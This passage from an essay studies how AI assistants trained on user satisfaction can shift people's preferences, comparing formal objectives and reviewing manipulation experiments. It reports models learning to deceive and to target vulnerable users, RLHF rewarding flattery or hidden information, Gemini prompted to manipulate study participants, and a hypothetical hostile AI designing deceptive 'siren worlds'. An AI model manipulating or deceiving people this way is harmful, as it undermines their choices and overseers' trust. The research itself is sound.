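Consent may matter more. A music student often wants to appreciate music better before she is able to. Agnes Callard calls this aspiration, and thinks people can rationally pursue something whose value they only partly understand at first, as when someone sets out to become a wine connoisseur. However, children are schooled without their consent, and people can ask to be conditioned. Someone afraid of flying might ask a therapist to reduce the fear through repeated exposure, and few would think less of her calm afterwards.

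Another possibility is that education leaves people better able to change their minds again. The educated Maya can tire of Bach, compare other ways of living and go back to bookkeeping. If the drug keeps her attached to rehearsals whatever else she learns, she can no longer correct a mistake. This would also explain why the therapy seems acceptable, since it removes a fear that was limiting the patient's choices. But education closes off some pleasures too, since Maya may never enjoy her old choir again once she can hear that it is out of tune.

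None of these explanations fits every case, and Pettigrew (2021) remarks in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that the questions preference change raises about autonomy "have hardly been considered at all". Someone who thinks that only satisfaction matters can reply that there is nothing to explain. On this view, people distrust conditioning because those who use it in real life usually serve their own interests, and the example leaves that out. The reply is consistent, but building its principle into an AI would be dangerous. If equal satisfaction is equally good, the assistant should change Maya whenever that is easier than giving her a life she already wants.

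## A formal comparison of which preferences an AI could optimise

Engineers could build an assistant that changes what Maya wants without deciding that it should. They usually train an AI to maximise a score. If the score depends on how satisfied people are, training reinforces any behaviour that raises it, even if that behaviour changes what people want.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mathematically compares eight answers to the question of which of a person's preferences an AI should optimise. In one example, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If its developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learnt that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well, so Alice eats badly and feels content.

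### A decision process in which preferences can change

The usual model for training an AI to act is the Markov decision process. It has four parts:

- states, which are the situations that can arise, such as how much Maya has saved and which courses are open
- actions, such as paying a fee or cancelling a course
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after each action
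- a reward function, which scores each step.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total score over $H$ steps, where $H$ is called the horizon:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $R$ is the reward function. The model has only one reward function, and the AI's actions cannot change it.

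Carroll and colleagues replace $R$ with a family of reward functions, $R_\theta$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for what they call the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how the person judges the AI's actions, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Each action now influences both the next situation and the person's next cognitive state:

$$(s_t,\theta_t,a_t)\ \longrightarrow\ (s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}).$$

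The result is a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. If the assistant cancels Maya's course, that step might score −5 under her morning preferences and 5 under her evening preferences. An ordinary Markov decision process would include only one of these scores.

A case is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by every set of preferences the person could come to have. The decision about Maya's course is ambiguous, but her tax bill is an unambiguous case because paying it on time is probably best by both her morning and her evening preferences.

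Carroll and colleagues prove that it is always possible to treat preferences as one more feature of the situation and keep a single reward function, once someone has decided how to score whole histories, including the changes of mind in them. This approach may seem simpler, but the proof doesn't help anyone decide how to score those histories.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

At each step of the main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step; otherwise, he has his original outlook. The table gives the score for one step.

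| Scored by | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original preferences | 10 | −100 |
| Bob's altered preferences | −100 | 100 |

The case is normatively ambiguous because his original preferences imply that the AI should never show him this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while his altered preferences imply that it should always show it, even if he stops being one.

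Suppose the AI scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that moment and adds up the results. The first act of influence scores −100, because Bob still has his original preferences. Each later one scores 100. Over $H$ steps, the totals are

$$\text{always influence: } -100 + 100(H-1) = 100H-200, \qquad \text{do nothing: } 10H.$$

With two steps, influencing Bob scores 0 and doing nothing scores 20. With three steps, influencing him scores 100 and doing nothing scores 30. So whenever the horizon is longer than two steps, the AI scores highest by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he opposed this at the start.

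One could reply that if Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his first score should be far below −100. But if he is allowed to lower that score until it outweighs all the later ones, his altered self is allowed to raise the later ones in response, and this could go on forever. Someone who trusts the scores could instead accept that Bob is better off converted. That requires his scores before and after the change to be on the same scale, which Pettigrew's weighted average of selves also requires.

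Another example from Carroll and colleagues is harder to accept. By the person's original preferences, doing nothing scores 5 and influencing them scores 0. By the altered preferences, doing nothing scores 25 and influencing them scores 20. Both sets of preferences favour doing nothing at every step, but an AI that adds up each moment's score will influence the person because both actions score higher under the altered preferences. Over three steps, influencing the person twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, while doing nothing throughout scores 15.

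Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of preferences, no randomness and no way to reverse a change in preferences. If the best average score per step is even slightly higher after the change than without it, the AI will favour influence once the horizon is long enough, because the initial loss happens only once while the gain continues.

A short horizon doesn't reliably prevent influence either. Clickbait gets more clicks today and leaves users disillusioned later, so a recommender that optimises only one step ahead will recommend it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a recommender with a longer horizon can learn slower kinds of influence, such as making people addicted.

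### Serving the preferences a person started with

An AI could instead score every step by the preferences Bob had at the start. It then seems to gain nothing by changing them. If he starts with his original outlook, the AI leaves him alone.

Suppose that Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers record his preferences. The AI keeps showing him conspiracy theories, since each step scores 100 by the recorded preferences. If he returns to his original outlook and wants the AI to stop, it shows him more until he is a conspiracy theorist again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. It is a small-scale version of the lock-in that a government could cause in a society. Recording Bob's preferences again may not help, because by then he will probably ask for more conspiracy theories.

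The same thing could happen less dramatically with a therapy chatbot. If a user endorses an unhealthy way of thinking when the developers record his preferences, a chatbot trained to serve those preferences may encourage it, even if he would otherwise have come to question it.

Serving initial preferences can also change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life. An assistant that serves his initial preferences will push him to become a poet and keep him one, even though each step as a poet scores −10 by his new preferences.

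Whether this wrongs Derek depends on what kind of desire he had. Parfit described some desires as "implicitly conditional on their own persistence" (quoted in Shaw 2020, *Desire and Satisfaction*). For example, someone who wants to go swimming this evening usually wants to go only if they still feel like it then. Derek's ambition may not be conditional in this way.

Philosophers disagree about whether such a desire still counts after the person has lost it. In *Past Desires and the Dead*, Luper reports Parfit's view that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about, but doubts his argument for it. The abstract of a University of Oxford talk, *Past Desires and Well-being*, attributes to H. E. Baber the view that fulfilling a past, unconditional desire can still benefit a person, and the speaker argues against this view. An AI that serves initial preferences would act in line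 with Baber's view.

### The eight objectives

In the table, $R_\theta(t)$ is the score of step $t$ under preferences $\theta$. The person's preferences are $\theta_0$ at the start, $\theta_t$ at step $t$ and $\theta_H$ at the end.

| Objective | What the AI maximises | Why it appeals | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$ | The person living through each moment judges it | The AI gains by making people easier to satisfy |
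| Final reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(t)$ | People often judge better in hindsight | It ignores every objection the person had before the influence |
| Initial reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(t)$ | The AI seems to gain nothing by changing preferences | It causes lock-in, can still change preferences, and may leave the person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | $\sum_t\sum_\theta P(\theta_t=\theta \mid \text{inaction})\,R_\theta(t)$ | People's standards can develop as they would have without the AI | It gives up on helping people improve their preferences further, and the AI may still influence them |
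| Constrained real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$, with preferences developing exactly as they would under inaction | It rules out influence and then serves current preferences | It also rules out good influence, and may leave little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | $R_{\theta_t}(t)$, one step at a time | The AI cannot plan to profit from later preferences | Some influence pays off at once, and the AI is less capable |
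| Privileged reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}(t)$ for one chosen $\theta^*$ | It uses the right preferences, if someone can identify them | Somebody must choose them, and serving them can drive the person away from them |
| ParetoUD | No total: the policy must score at least as well as inaction by every reachable $\theta$, with no further gain for one at no cost to another | No version of the person is worse off than without the AI | Often only inaction qualifies |

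ParetoUD is short for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability. Carroll and colleagues proposed it themselves, along with constrained real-time reward.

The next table shows what an AI would do under each objective when Bob starts with his original preferences and the horizon is longer than two steps.

| Objective | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
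| Final reward | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry, then stops at the last step |
| Initial reward | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged reward, using original preferences | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
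| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

The result for Derek under final reward is the strangest. He dislikes being a poet, so an AI that kept pushing him until the end would get a bad final judgement. If the AI stops just before the end, his old ambition returns, and he looks back with approval on years he disliked at the time.

Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD leave both men alone, and they do it by having the AI do nothing.

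Carroll and colleagues argue that developers already use several of these objectives without saying so. Training recommenders on clicks over long periods resembles optimising real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. RLHF resembles optimising final reward, because raters judge a response after reading it, so the language model can score well by flattering them or hiding information from them. RLHF also resembles optimising myopic reward if each response counts as one step. These comparisons depend on strong simplifying assumptions, including that the AI can always tell which cognitive state a person is in.

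There is some experimental evidence that such training produces manipulation. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learnt to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learnt to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. The experiment doesn't measure how often this happens with real users, but it suggests that a developer who looks only at typical conversations could miss the manipulation.

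### Which objectives defer to which preferences

Three of the objectives defer to present preferences in some sense. Real-time reward uses each moment's preferences but lets the AI plan to change them. Myopic reward also uses each moment's preferences, but the AI plans only one step ahead. Initial reward permanently uses the preferences from a single moment, as if Maya's assistant never asked her again after the pollster's visit.

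A defender of present preferences wants an assistant that keeps asking what the person wants and always plans by the latest answer. Carroll and colleagues also analyse this version. The assistant never converts Bob to conspiracy theories if he starts with his original outlook, and if he later drops such theories by chance, it accepts that. It still pushes Derek into poetry, but stops as soon as he dislikes it. This is much better than lock-in, but if somebody else has already converted Bob, the assistant keeps feeding him conspiracy theories because he asks for them.

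Final reward uses a person's last judgement, but its formula doesn't require accurate information, time or balanced reflection, so that judgement may not be a considered view. If Maya's session ended inside the scenario, her yes would be the final judgement.

Privileged reward is the closest match, because the chosen $\theta^*$ could be the preferences behind a considered view. Carroll and colleagues put coherent extrapolated volition in this category, but note that its ideal preferences are probably unreachable, meaning that no policy would lead the actual person to have them. Even if Maya could reach the considered view that $\theta^*$ stood for, an assistant that served it before she got there might drive her away from it, as Derek's assistant drove him away from poetry.

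Under natural shifts reward and constrained real-time reward, the AI defers to neither present preferences nor considered views. Both objectives rely on how people's preferences would have developed without the AI, which nobody can observe once the AI is in use. That development need not be good either, since Bob might have found the conspiracy theories anyway.

### Requiring every possible preference to approve

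ParetoUD requires the AI's policy to score at least as well over the whole period as doing nothing would, according to every reachable set of preferences. Pettigrew has proposed a similar condition for nudges, that people should approve of a nudge both beforehand and afterwards.

In Bob's case, the veto leaves the AI no room at all. If it shows him conspiracy theories in $k$ of the $H$ steps, the total by his original preferences is

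$$10(H-k) - 100k = 10H - 110k.$$

Doing nothing scores $10H$, so a single act of influence is already too many.

The rule does allow some influence. Carroll and colleagues describe Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher would all rate staying stuck as the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career, but the rule gives no basis for choosing between them.

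Maya's case is more like Bob's than Taylor's. If a future without paid work ranks below her present life on her morning preferences, the rule forbids any policy that would lead her there, however happy she would be. Preferences she never comes to have can also rule out a policy. If an AI could turn her into a fanatic about hard work, the fanatic's preferences count, even if the AI would never do it. An AI that is better at changing people could give them more sets of preferences, so the rule permits it less.

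Doing nothing is not always a neutral baseline. If Maya's assistant does nothing, nobody pays her course fee and she loses her place, the outcome her evening answer favoured. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction can be hard to define. In their clickbait example, they count recommending ordinary news as doing nothing, and call the choice somewhat arbitrary. If inaction is the only policy that qualifies, they suggest asking whether to build the system at all.

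### Limits on how an AI may change people

Kanwal and Tran think ParetoUD is too cautious to be useful, because AI systems will influence people whatever their designers intend. Their alternative, constructive alignment, has the AI maximise its best estimate of a person's wellbeing within limits on how it may change them.

Their model separates beliefs from preferences, and what the AI does from how it presents information and asks questions. The framing of her scenario would belong to the latter, which designers and institutions control.

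They propose five constraints:

- **Inner coherence.** The AI may create only so much conflict between a person's short-term wants, practical goals, sense of identity and general values. The conflict at each step adds to a running total, which must stay below a limit.
- **Reflective endorsement.** At the end, the person must not be too dissatisfied with what happened. If $\tau$ is the whole course of events and $\theta_T$ the person's final preferences, the constraint is $D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T) < \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$, where $D_{\text{refl}}$ measures dissatisfaction in hindsight.
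- **Bounded influence.** The person's preferences must stay close to what they would have been under some baseline. If $\Delta_\theta(t)$ is the gap at step $t$, then $\sum_t \Delta_\theta(t) \le B$, and no single gap may exceed $\delta_{\max}$.
- **Epistemic integrity.** The AI must not be expected to increase the factual errors in beliefs that shape the person's preferences.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less certain the AI is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open. Kanwal and Tran don't give a formula for this.

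Reflective endorsement is meant to protect people from choices they would regret, but it measures regret by their final preferences, which the AI may have produced. On its own, the constraint can therefore penalise failed attempts to influence people while allowing successful ones. If the AI converts Bob completely, he has no regrets and the constraint is satisfied. If it tries and fails, Bob keeps his original outlook and resents the attempt, which may break the constraint.

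*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a similar danger, in which a system gradually shifts people's wishes towards its own objectives and then appears to serve those wishes.

Kanwal and Tran mention other versions, such as requiring endorsement over a period rather than only at the end. This would help if Bob's conversion wore off, or if the period included the time before it. If the period began after a lasting conversion, he would endorse it throughout.

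The other constraints have to cover the cases that reflective endorsement misses. Epistemic integrity probably protects Bob, because conspiracy theories usually contain false claims. It would protect Maya less well, because an accurate description of choir practice can shift her preferences without giving her a false belief. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) points out that even an accurate, balanced and unbiased answer can steer someone towards what an advertiser wants.

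Bounded influence would limit both cases, but it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Because the formula adds up the gap at every step, a small change that lasts can count for more than a large one that soon fades. A gap of 1 that lasts 50 weeks adds as much to the total as a gap of 10 that lasts 5. A music course that gave Maya a lifelong love of Bach could exceed the limit, while a week of fierce propaganda that she soon forgot might stay within it. The cap $\delta_{\max}$ might stop the propaganda. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit how fast preferences change, but as written it limits how far preferences may be from the baseline at any moment, however slowly they changed.

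Much also depends on the baseline. For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the AI with a human tutor instead of with no intervention, which would leave much more room for Maya to learn to love Bach. They also accept that no intervention is an inadequate baseline for someone already heading towards something harmful, such as addiction. They describe the choices behind their five constraints as normative and don't claim that these constraints are the only correct ones.

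### Diana and the personal trainer

Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which leaves her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. By her tired preferences, a nudge scores −100 and doing nothing scores 10. By her energised preferences, a nudge scores 100 and doing nothing scores −100.

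Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and would not want the other AI to convert Bob. The states, actions, transitions and scores are the same in the two cases, so no objective based only on them can give both results. If the AIs optimise real-time reward, they nudge Diana and convert Bob. If they optimise initial reward, they leave both alone, provided Diana starts tired and Bob starts unconverted. The same numbers could also describe a teacher who makes a reluctant pupil read novels until she loves them.

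Some people would leave Diana on the couch because she has said she doesn't want to be nudged. This pair of examples causes them no difficulty, but to avoid the problem altogether they would have to find the reluctant pupil's case just as objectionable.

A more common reply is that the descriptions leave out what matters, such as the fact that conspiracy theories mislead people and exercise doesn't, or that Diana may wish, even while tired, that she were someone who exercised. Carroll and colleagues agree that a richer model could help, and suggest letting people score changes in their own preferences directly. But Diana might score the same change differently when tired than when energised, and someone would then have to choose between those scores too.

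Developers could also add a variable for whether the AI changed someone's mind by giving them reasons or by bypassing their reasoning. This variable would distinguish the teacher from the conspiracy theories. But the developers would first have to decide what counts as bypassing someone's reasoning, and find a way to detect it in an ordinary conversation.

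## When a scenario manipulates, and how to test for it

Philosophers have tried for decades to say what separates manipulation from honest persuasion, and they still disagree. Suppose three writers each describe Maya's life without paid work, and she says yes to that future after reading any of them:

- One writer says that parliament has passed a law guaranteeing everyone an income, knowing that it hasn't.
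- Another says nothing false, but describes the choir and her father's kitchen at length and leaves out who could cut the income.
- The last says nothing false either, and covers the empty Mondays and the doubts about the income as fully as the choir. In one scene Maya spends her father's last weeks at his bedside, and she cries when she reads it.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, take three marks of manipulation from the philosophical literature. The influencer hides the influence or its purpose, exploits a weakness in how people think or feel, and tailors the influence to the person. An act can count as manipulation without having all three. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define manipulation as deliberately getting around or weakening a person's ability to reason, and contrast it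 with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that the person can examine.

| Scenario | Is something hidden? | Does it get around her reasoning? | Does it exploit a weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | Yes, the lie | Akbulut and colleagues count deception as manipulation, though Maya may reason perfectly well from the lie | Perhaps only her trust in the writer |
| One-sided | Yes, unless the writer admits the omission | Unclear, since she gets real reasons but only some of them | Only if the writer counted on one, such as a bad week at work |
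| Balanced and moving | No | Only if grief stops her thinking | Only if the writer chose the scene because she is easily upset |

The accounts differ most on the one-sided scenario. If its first page were labelled "written by a campaign for a public income", many people would call it advocacy, like a barrister's closing speech, which suggests that the problem was hiding who wrote it. But people can also manipulate openly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists tactics that could reasonably be called manipulation, including continual nagging and making it clear that one will sulk if refused.

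Getting around someone's reasoning doesn't describe the one-sided scenario well either, because the scenario's writer relies on Maya to reason soundly. She values time with her father, the scenario shows that she would have more of it, and she draws the sensible conclusion from what she has been given.

Maya's tears at the balanced scenario are hard to interpret. They may show her how much those weeks with her father would matter, in which case they belong to her reasoning. A further account, which the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996, treats manipulation as trickery, an attempt to give someone a belief, desire or emotion that the manipulator thinks is faulty. On this account, a writer who thinks grief is the right response to a father's death isn't tricking Maya by making her feel it. *Interpersonal Manipulation* credits the account with avoiding the counterexamples to hidden influence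 and bypassed reason, but still rejects it. One problem is that an enthusiastic writer who sincerely believes no government would ever cut the income may leave out that risk with a clear conscience. Maya's picture then has the same gap as if the writer had hidden the risk deliberately.

These accounts are mostly ways to judge the person doing the influencing, but Maya's assistant has to determine whether her answer is reliable. If the writer of the false scenario had honestly misread the news about the law, her yes would be just as unreliable, even though nobody would have manipulated her.

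Maya's own impression of the scenario won't settle whether it manipulates her. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI moved beliefs substantially in both directions. People who talked to the AI promoting the conspiracy rated it as more informative and collaborative, and trusted AI more afterwards. Telling the AI to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and later corrections reversed its effect. Those remedies would deal with the false scenario, but an instruction to be accurate might not fix the one-sided one.

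### Siren worlds

A scenario can mislead people even if nobody meant it to. Stuart Armstrong, who proposed the one-step hypotheticals, imagines a hostile AI that designs a future to look as attractive as possible to anyone inspecting it, while hiding what is terrible about it. He calls such a future a siren world. He points out that if siren worlds are possible, someone who searches through enough possible futures for the most attractive one may find a siren world even if no AI designed it.

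The more futures someone searches, the more likely they are to pick a siren world. Suppose, for illustration, that one possible future in a thousand is good, and that one in a million is a siren world, which people rate above every good one. Someone who inspects 10,000 futures will find about ten good ones and has only about a 1% chance of finding a siren world. Someone who inspects ten million will find about 10,000 good ones and about ten siren worlds. Picking the highest-rated future then almost certainly means picking a siren world, even though good futures are still about a thousand times more common.

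There is a milder version of the problem that needs no sirens. Suppose a future's rating $R$ is the sum of its real quality $Q$ and a surface appeal $A$ that has nothing to do with quality:

$$R = Q + A.$$

If a future's rating is the sum of its quality and its appeal, and both follow bell curves of equal width, a future that people rate 4 points above average is, on average, only 2 points better than average. The other 2 points come from appeal. Searching harder for a high rating therefore selects for more appeal as well as more quality.

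But in this version the highest-rated future is still the best bet, and readers of Armstrong's argument objected that he had not shown why searching harder should make things worse. The reply has to be that, beyond some point, making a future more appealing also makes it worse. That is plausible for many futures. A government that spends all its money on visible comforts has none left for courts and auditors, and a visitor would not notice their absence in an afternoon. It is plausible for scenarios too, since a writer limited to a thousand words must cut a sentence about the income for every sentence added about the choir.

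A company could produce Maya's scenario this way without wanting to deceive her. Suppose its software writes 10,000 versions of the afternoon, tests them on users and keeps the ones they rate highest. Versions that explain who could cut the income make people uneasy, so they score lower and are discarded. Nobody told the software to omit anything, and no employee could say afterwards why the surviving version leaves out who could cut the income.

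Armstrong advises searching less widely and settling for a future that is good enough. For scenarios, that would mean writing a few versions for stated reasons and choosing between them without using the ratings.

### What AI can do to people's views

Scenarios can mislead people even when no one is manipulating them, so researchers have reason to measure how a scenario affects the people who receive it, as well as what its author did. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on public policy, investment and health supplements. Participants gave an initial view on a scale from 0 to 100 and then learned more in one of three ways. Some turned over cards with arguments favouring one side. The others exchanged at least five messages with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards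 one side. With half of these participants, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. With the other half, they told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

Afterwards, the researchers gave participants a chance to act, such as by signing what they believed was a real petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

| Outcome | One-sided cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI also told to manipulate |
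|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated from their bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Investment: switched funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investment: staked their bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: gave up bonus for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

*Percentages calculated from the researchers' counts. "Changed sides" and "switched" cover only people who had leaned the other way at first. The differences in donations and supplement trials could be due to chance.*

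In the policy and investment experiments, beliefs changed more than behaviour. A scenario may therefore change what Maya says more than what she does, which is another reason to ask about both.

An AI judge checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model that had been told to manipulate and in 8.8% of the other replies, but the two versions were about equally successful on policy. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in people's views, while maligning other groups or casting doubt on outside sources of information was associated with more. These are only correlations, and the judge was unreliable on borderline cases, where it matched human labels only 57% of the time. Still, someone who vetted Maya's scenario by counting suspicious phrases could easily approve the more effective of two scenarios.

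These results are limited evidence about manipulation because everyone saw one-sided material, including the comparison group, who were given cards. The experiments compare the effect of a conversation to that of a slanted set of cards, but they don't measure how far either moved people from the views they would have held with balanced information. The totals also include people whom the AI persuaded with good arguments.

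Shen and colleagues tested more directly whether manipulative language predicts changes of mind. They had 1,035 people ask an AI for everyday advice, about investing or loneliness for example, and rate a related belief before and after. Some of the AIs had a hidden aim, harmful or benevolent, and some adapted to the person's profile. The researchers scored the conversations with four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion, and the scores did not track how far people's beliefs moved. Language models' predictions of the movement did better, correlating with it at about 0.3 to 0.5. Even a correlation of 0.5 leaves three-quarters of the variation unexplained, and some models regularly predicted too much change or too little.

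Results from simulated people are much tidier than results from real people. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had 13 language models talk to a simulated user and scored both the manipulation and the user's resistance. The more manipulative the model, the less the user resisted, with a correlation of −0.89. But that figure compares averages over hundreds of conversations, which hide individual differences, and the simulated user and the AI judge were both versions of GPT-4o. A company that tested its scenarios only on simulated readers might conclude that manipulation is easy to spot and its effects easy to predict, though the evidence from real people supports neither conclusion.

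### What openness does

If an influence is manipulative because it is hidden, revealing it should weaken it. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested this with 488 Americans who asked an AI for advice while it secretly steered them towards something harmful, such as risky investments. After the AI's third reply, about half of them saw a notice saying that the AI could be manipulative. From then on, tags under its replies named the kind of pressure it was using. Clicking on a reply highlighted the relevant words and explained which hidden aim they might serve.

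People without the interface moved 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the belief the AI was promoting, while people with it moved 3.3 points, 78% less. However, both groups became about 11 points more confident in their answers. Even when people could see the tags, they went along with the AI in about 40% of their messages and challenged its motives in fewer than 5%.

The tags were accurate because they came from a plan the AI wrote before each reply. A real manipulator wouldn't supply such a plan. When Smith and colleagues had a separate language model look for the tactics from the text alone, it hardly agreed with two human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other. The experiment also didn't include an honest adviser whose replies were mistakenly tagged, so we can't tell whether people became more discerning or just distrusted any reply with a warning under it.

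Other disclosures have had little effect. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which policy messages were just as persuasive when labeled as written by an AI as when labeled as written by a human expert. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued against conspiracy theories that people believed, and telling them beforehand that it would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect. Their belief still fell by about 9 points. Belief fell by fewer than 4 points when researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument.

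These experiments differ too much for a firm comparison, but they all fit the idea that people discount an influence when they learn something that gives them a reason to, such as that their adviser wants them to take risks with their savings. Knowing that a speaker wants to persuade them is no reason to ignore good evidence. If that is right, a label on Maya's scenario should state what its author wanted and what the author left out, since "Written by AI" would give her very little information.

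Covert influence can also be weak. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The others were ordinary, but some of their users had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the one open conversation moved it by 21.

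Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't make people sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly finds no real-world evidence of the persuasive power that AI shows in studies. But the experiment doesn't show that covertness makes influence weaker, since people in the covert group may rarely have raised the subject. It also had no group whose experience matched Maya's afternoon, which was as concentrated as the open conversation and, if the writer hid an aim from her, as covert as the eight weeks.

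### A test for scenarios

To find out whether a scenario informs people or steers them, researchers could compare it with a plain statement of the same facts and with an equally vivid scenario that points the other way:

1. They write a fact sheet about the future, marking guesses as guesses, and have people on both sides of the argument check it.
2. They ask independent authors for favourable and unfavourable scenarios. Every scenario must respect the fact sheet, and all must match in length and viewpoint. Readers who don't know the purpose rate how vivid each one is, and the authors revise until the ratings are close.
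3. They randomly assign participants to see nothing, the fact sheet alone, the fact sheet with one scenario, or the fact sheet with both scenarios in random order.
4. They tell a random half of the scenario readers what each author wanted and what each left out.
5. They ask everyone the same plain question, out of role, straight afterwards and again two weeks later.

The authors have to be independent because a single author could make the favourable scenario dazzling and the unfavourable one slightly dull. Each side should have several authors because writers differ in skill, as do AI models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive of those tested and xAI's Grok the least. Two different models could therefore produce a lopsided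 pair of scenarios even if both followed the same instructions.

The group that sees nothing shows how much answers change on their own. Most existing studies lack an opposing scenario, including the As-If Machine experiments, whose controls were an expert story and unrelated writing.

Suppose researchers run this test on the pollster's question with 400 people in each group. All the numbers here are invented.

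| What people have seen | Support for a future without paid work |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% |
| Fact sheet | 41% |
| Fact sheet and favourable scenario | 62% |
| Fact sheet and unfavourable scenario | 25% |
| Fact sheet and both scenarios, asked two weeks later | 45% |

The rise from 30% to 41% suggests that some people had been saying no because they didn't know or hadn't thought about something, such as the monthly income. With groups of this size, chance alone would rarely produce an 11-point gap. But we can't tell from the gap whether the sheet presented the important facts, and a sheet that opened with crime figures instead of the income might have lowered support. The 30% isn't a neutral starting point either, because it may partly reflect attachment to the familiar, which the reversal test is meant to expose.

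The two scenarios rest on the same facts but leave people 37 points apart. That is more than three times the effect of the fact sheet, so anyone who chooses which scenario people read can largely determine which view wins a majority. An answer given after reading only one scenario is therefore poor evidence of what people would think after reading both. But neither scenario is necessarily manipulative. The favourable one may have helped readers grasp for the first time what free mornings would mean to them, and the unfavourable one what it would be like if nobody expected them anywhere.

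The favourable scenario moved people 21 points relative to the fact sheet, and the unfavourable one moved them 16. With 400 people per group, that 5-point difference could easily be chance, and even a real difference might only mean that one author wrote better. The difference therefore doesn't show that the favourable author manipulated readers a little, or that the future has more good in it than bad.

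Two weeks after reading both scenarios, 45% say yes. This figure is the closest to a considered view, because people have had balanced material and some time, and are answering as themselves. It is only 4 points above the fact-sheet group's figure, a difference that chance could explain entirely. The researchers would need about 2,400 people per group to reliably detect such a small difference. They would also have to ask the fact-sheet group again after two weeks. If that group had also risen to 45%, the scenarios would have added nothing lasting to the average.

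The scenarios could still be useful if the average didn't change. People may have moved in both directions, or become able to say what their answer depends on, and a percentage would show neither. But if people who read the favourable scenario last said yes far more often than people who read it first, their answers would depend on the order, and the 45% would only be an average of the two groups.

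The disclosures add a separate check. If support among readers of the favourable scenario fell from 62% to about 41% when they learned what its author wanted and had left out, their extra support depended on not knowing this. If support stayed at 62%, the scenario would pass this check, though readers might also have ignored the disclosures.

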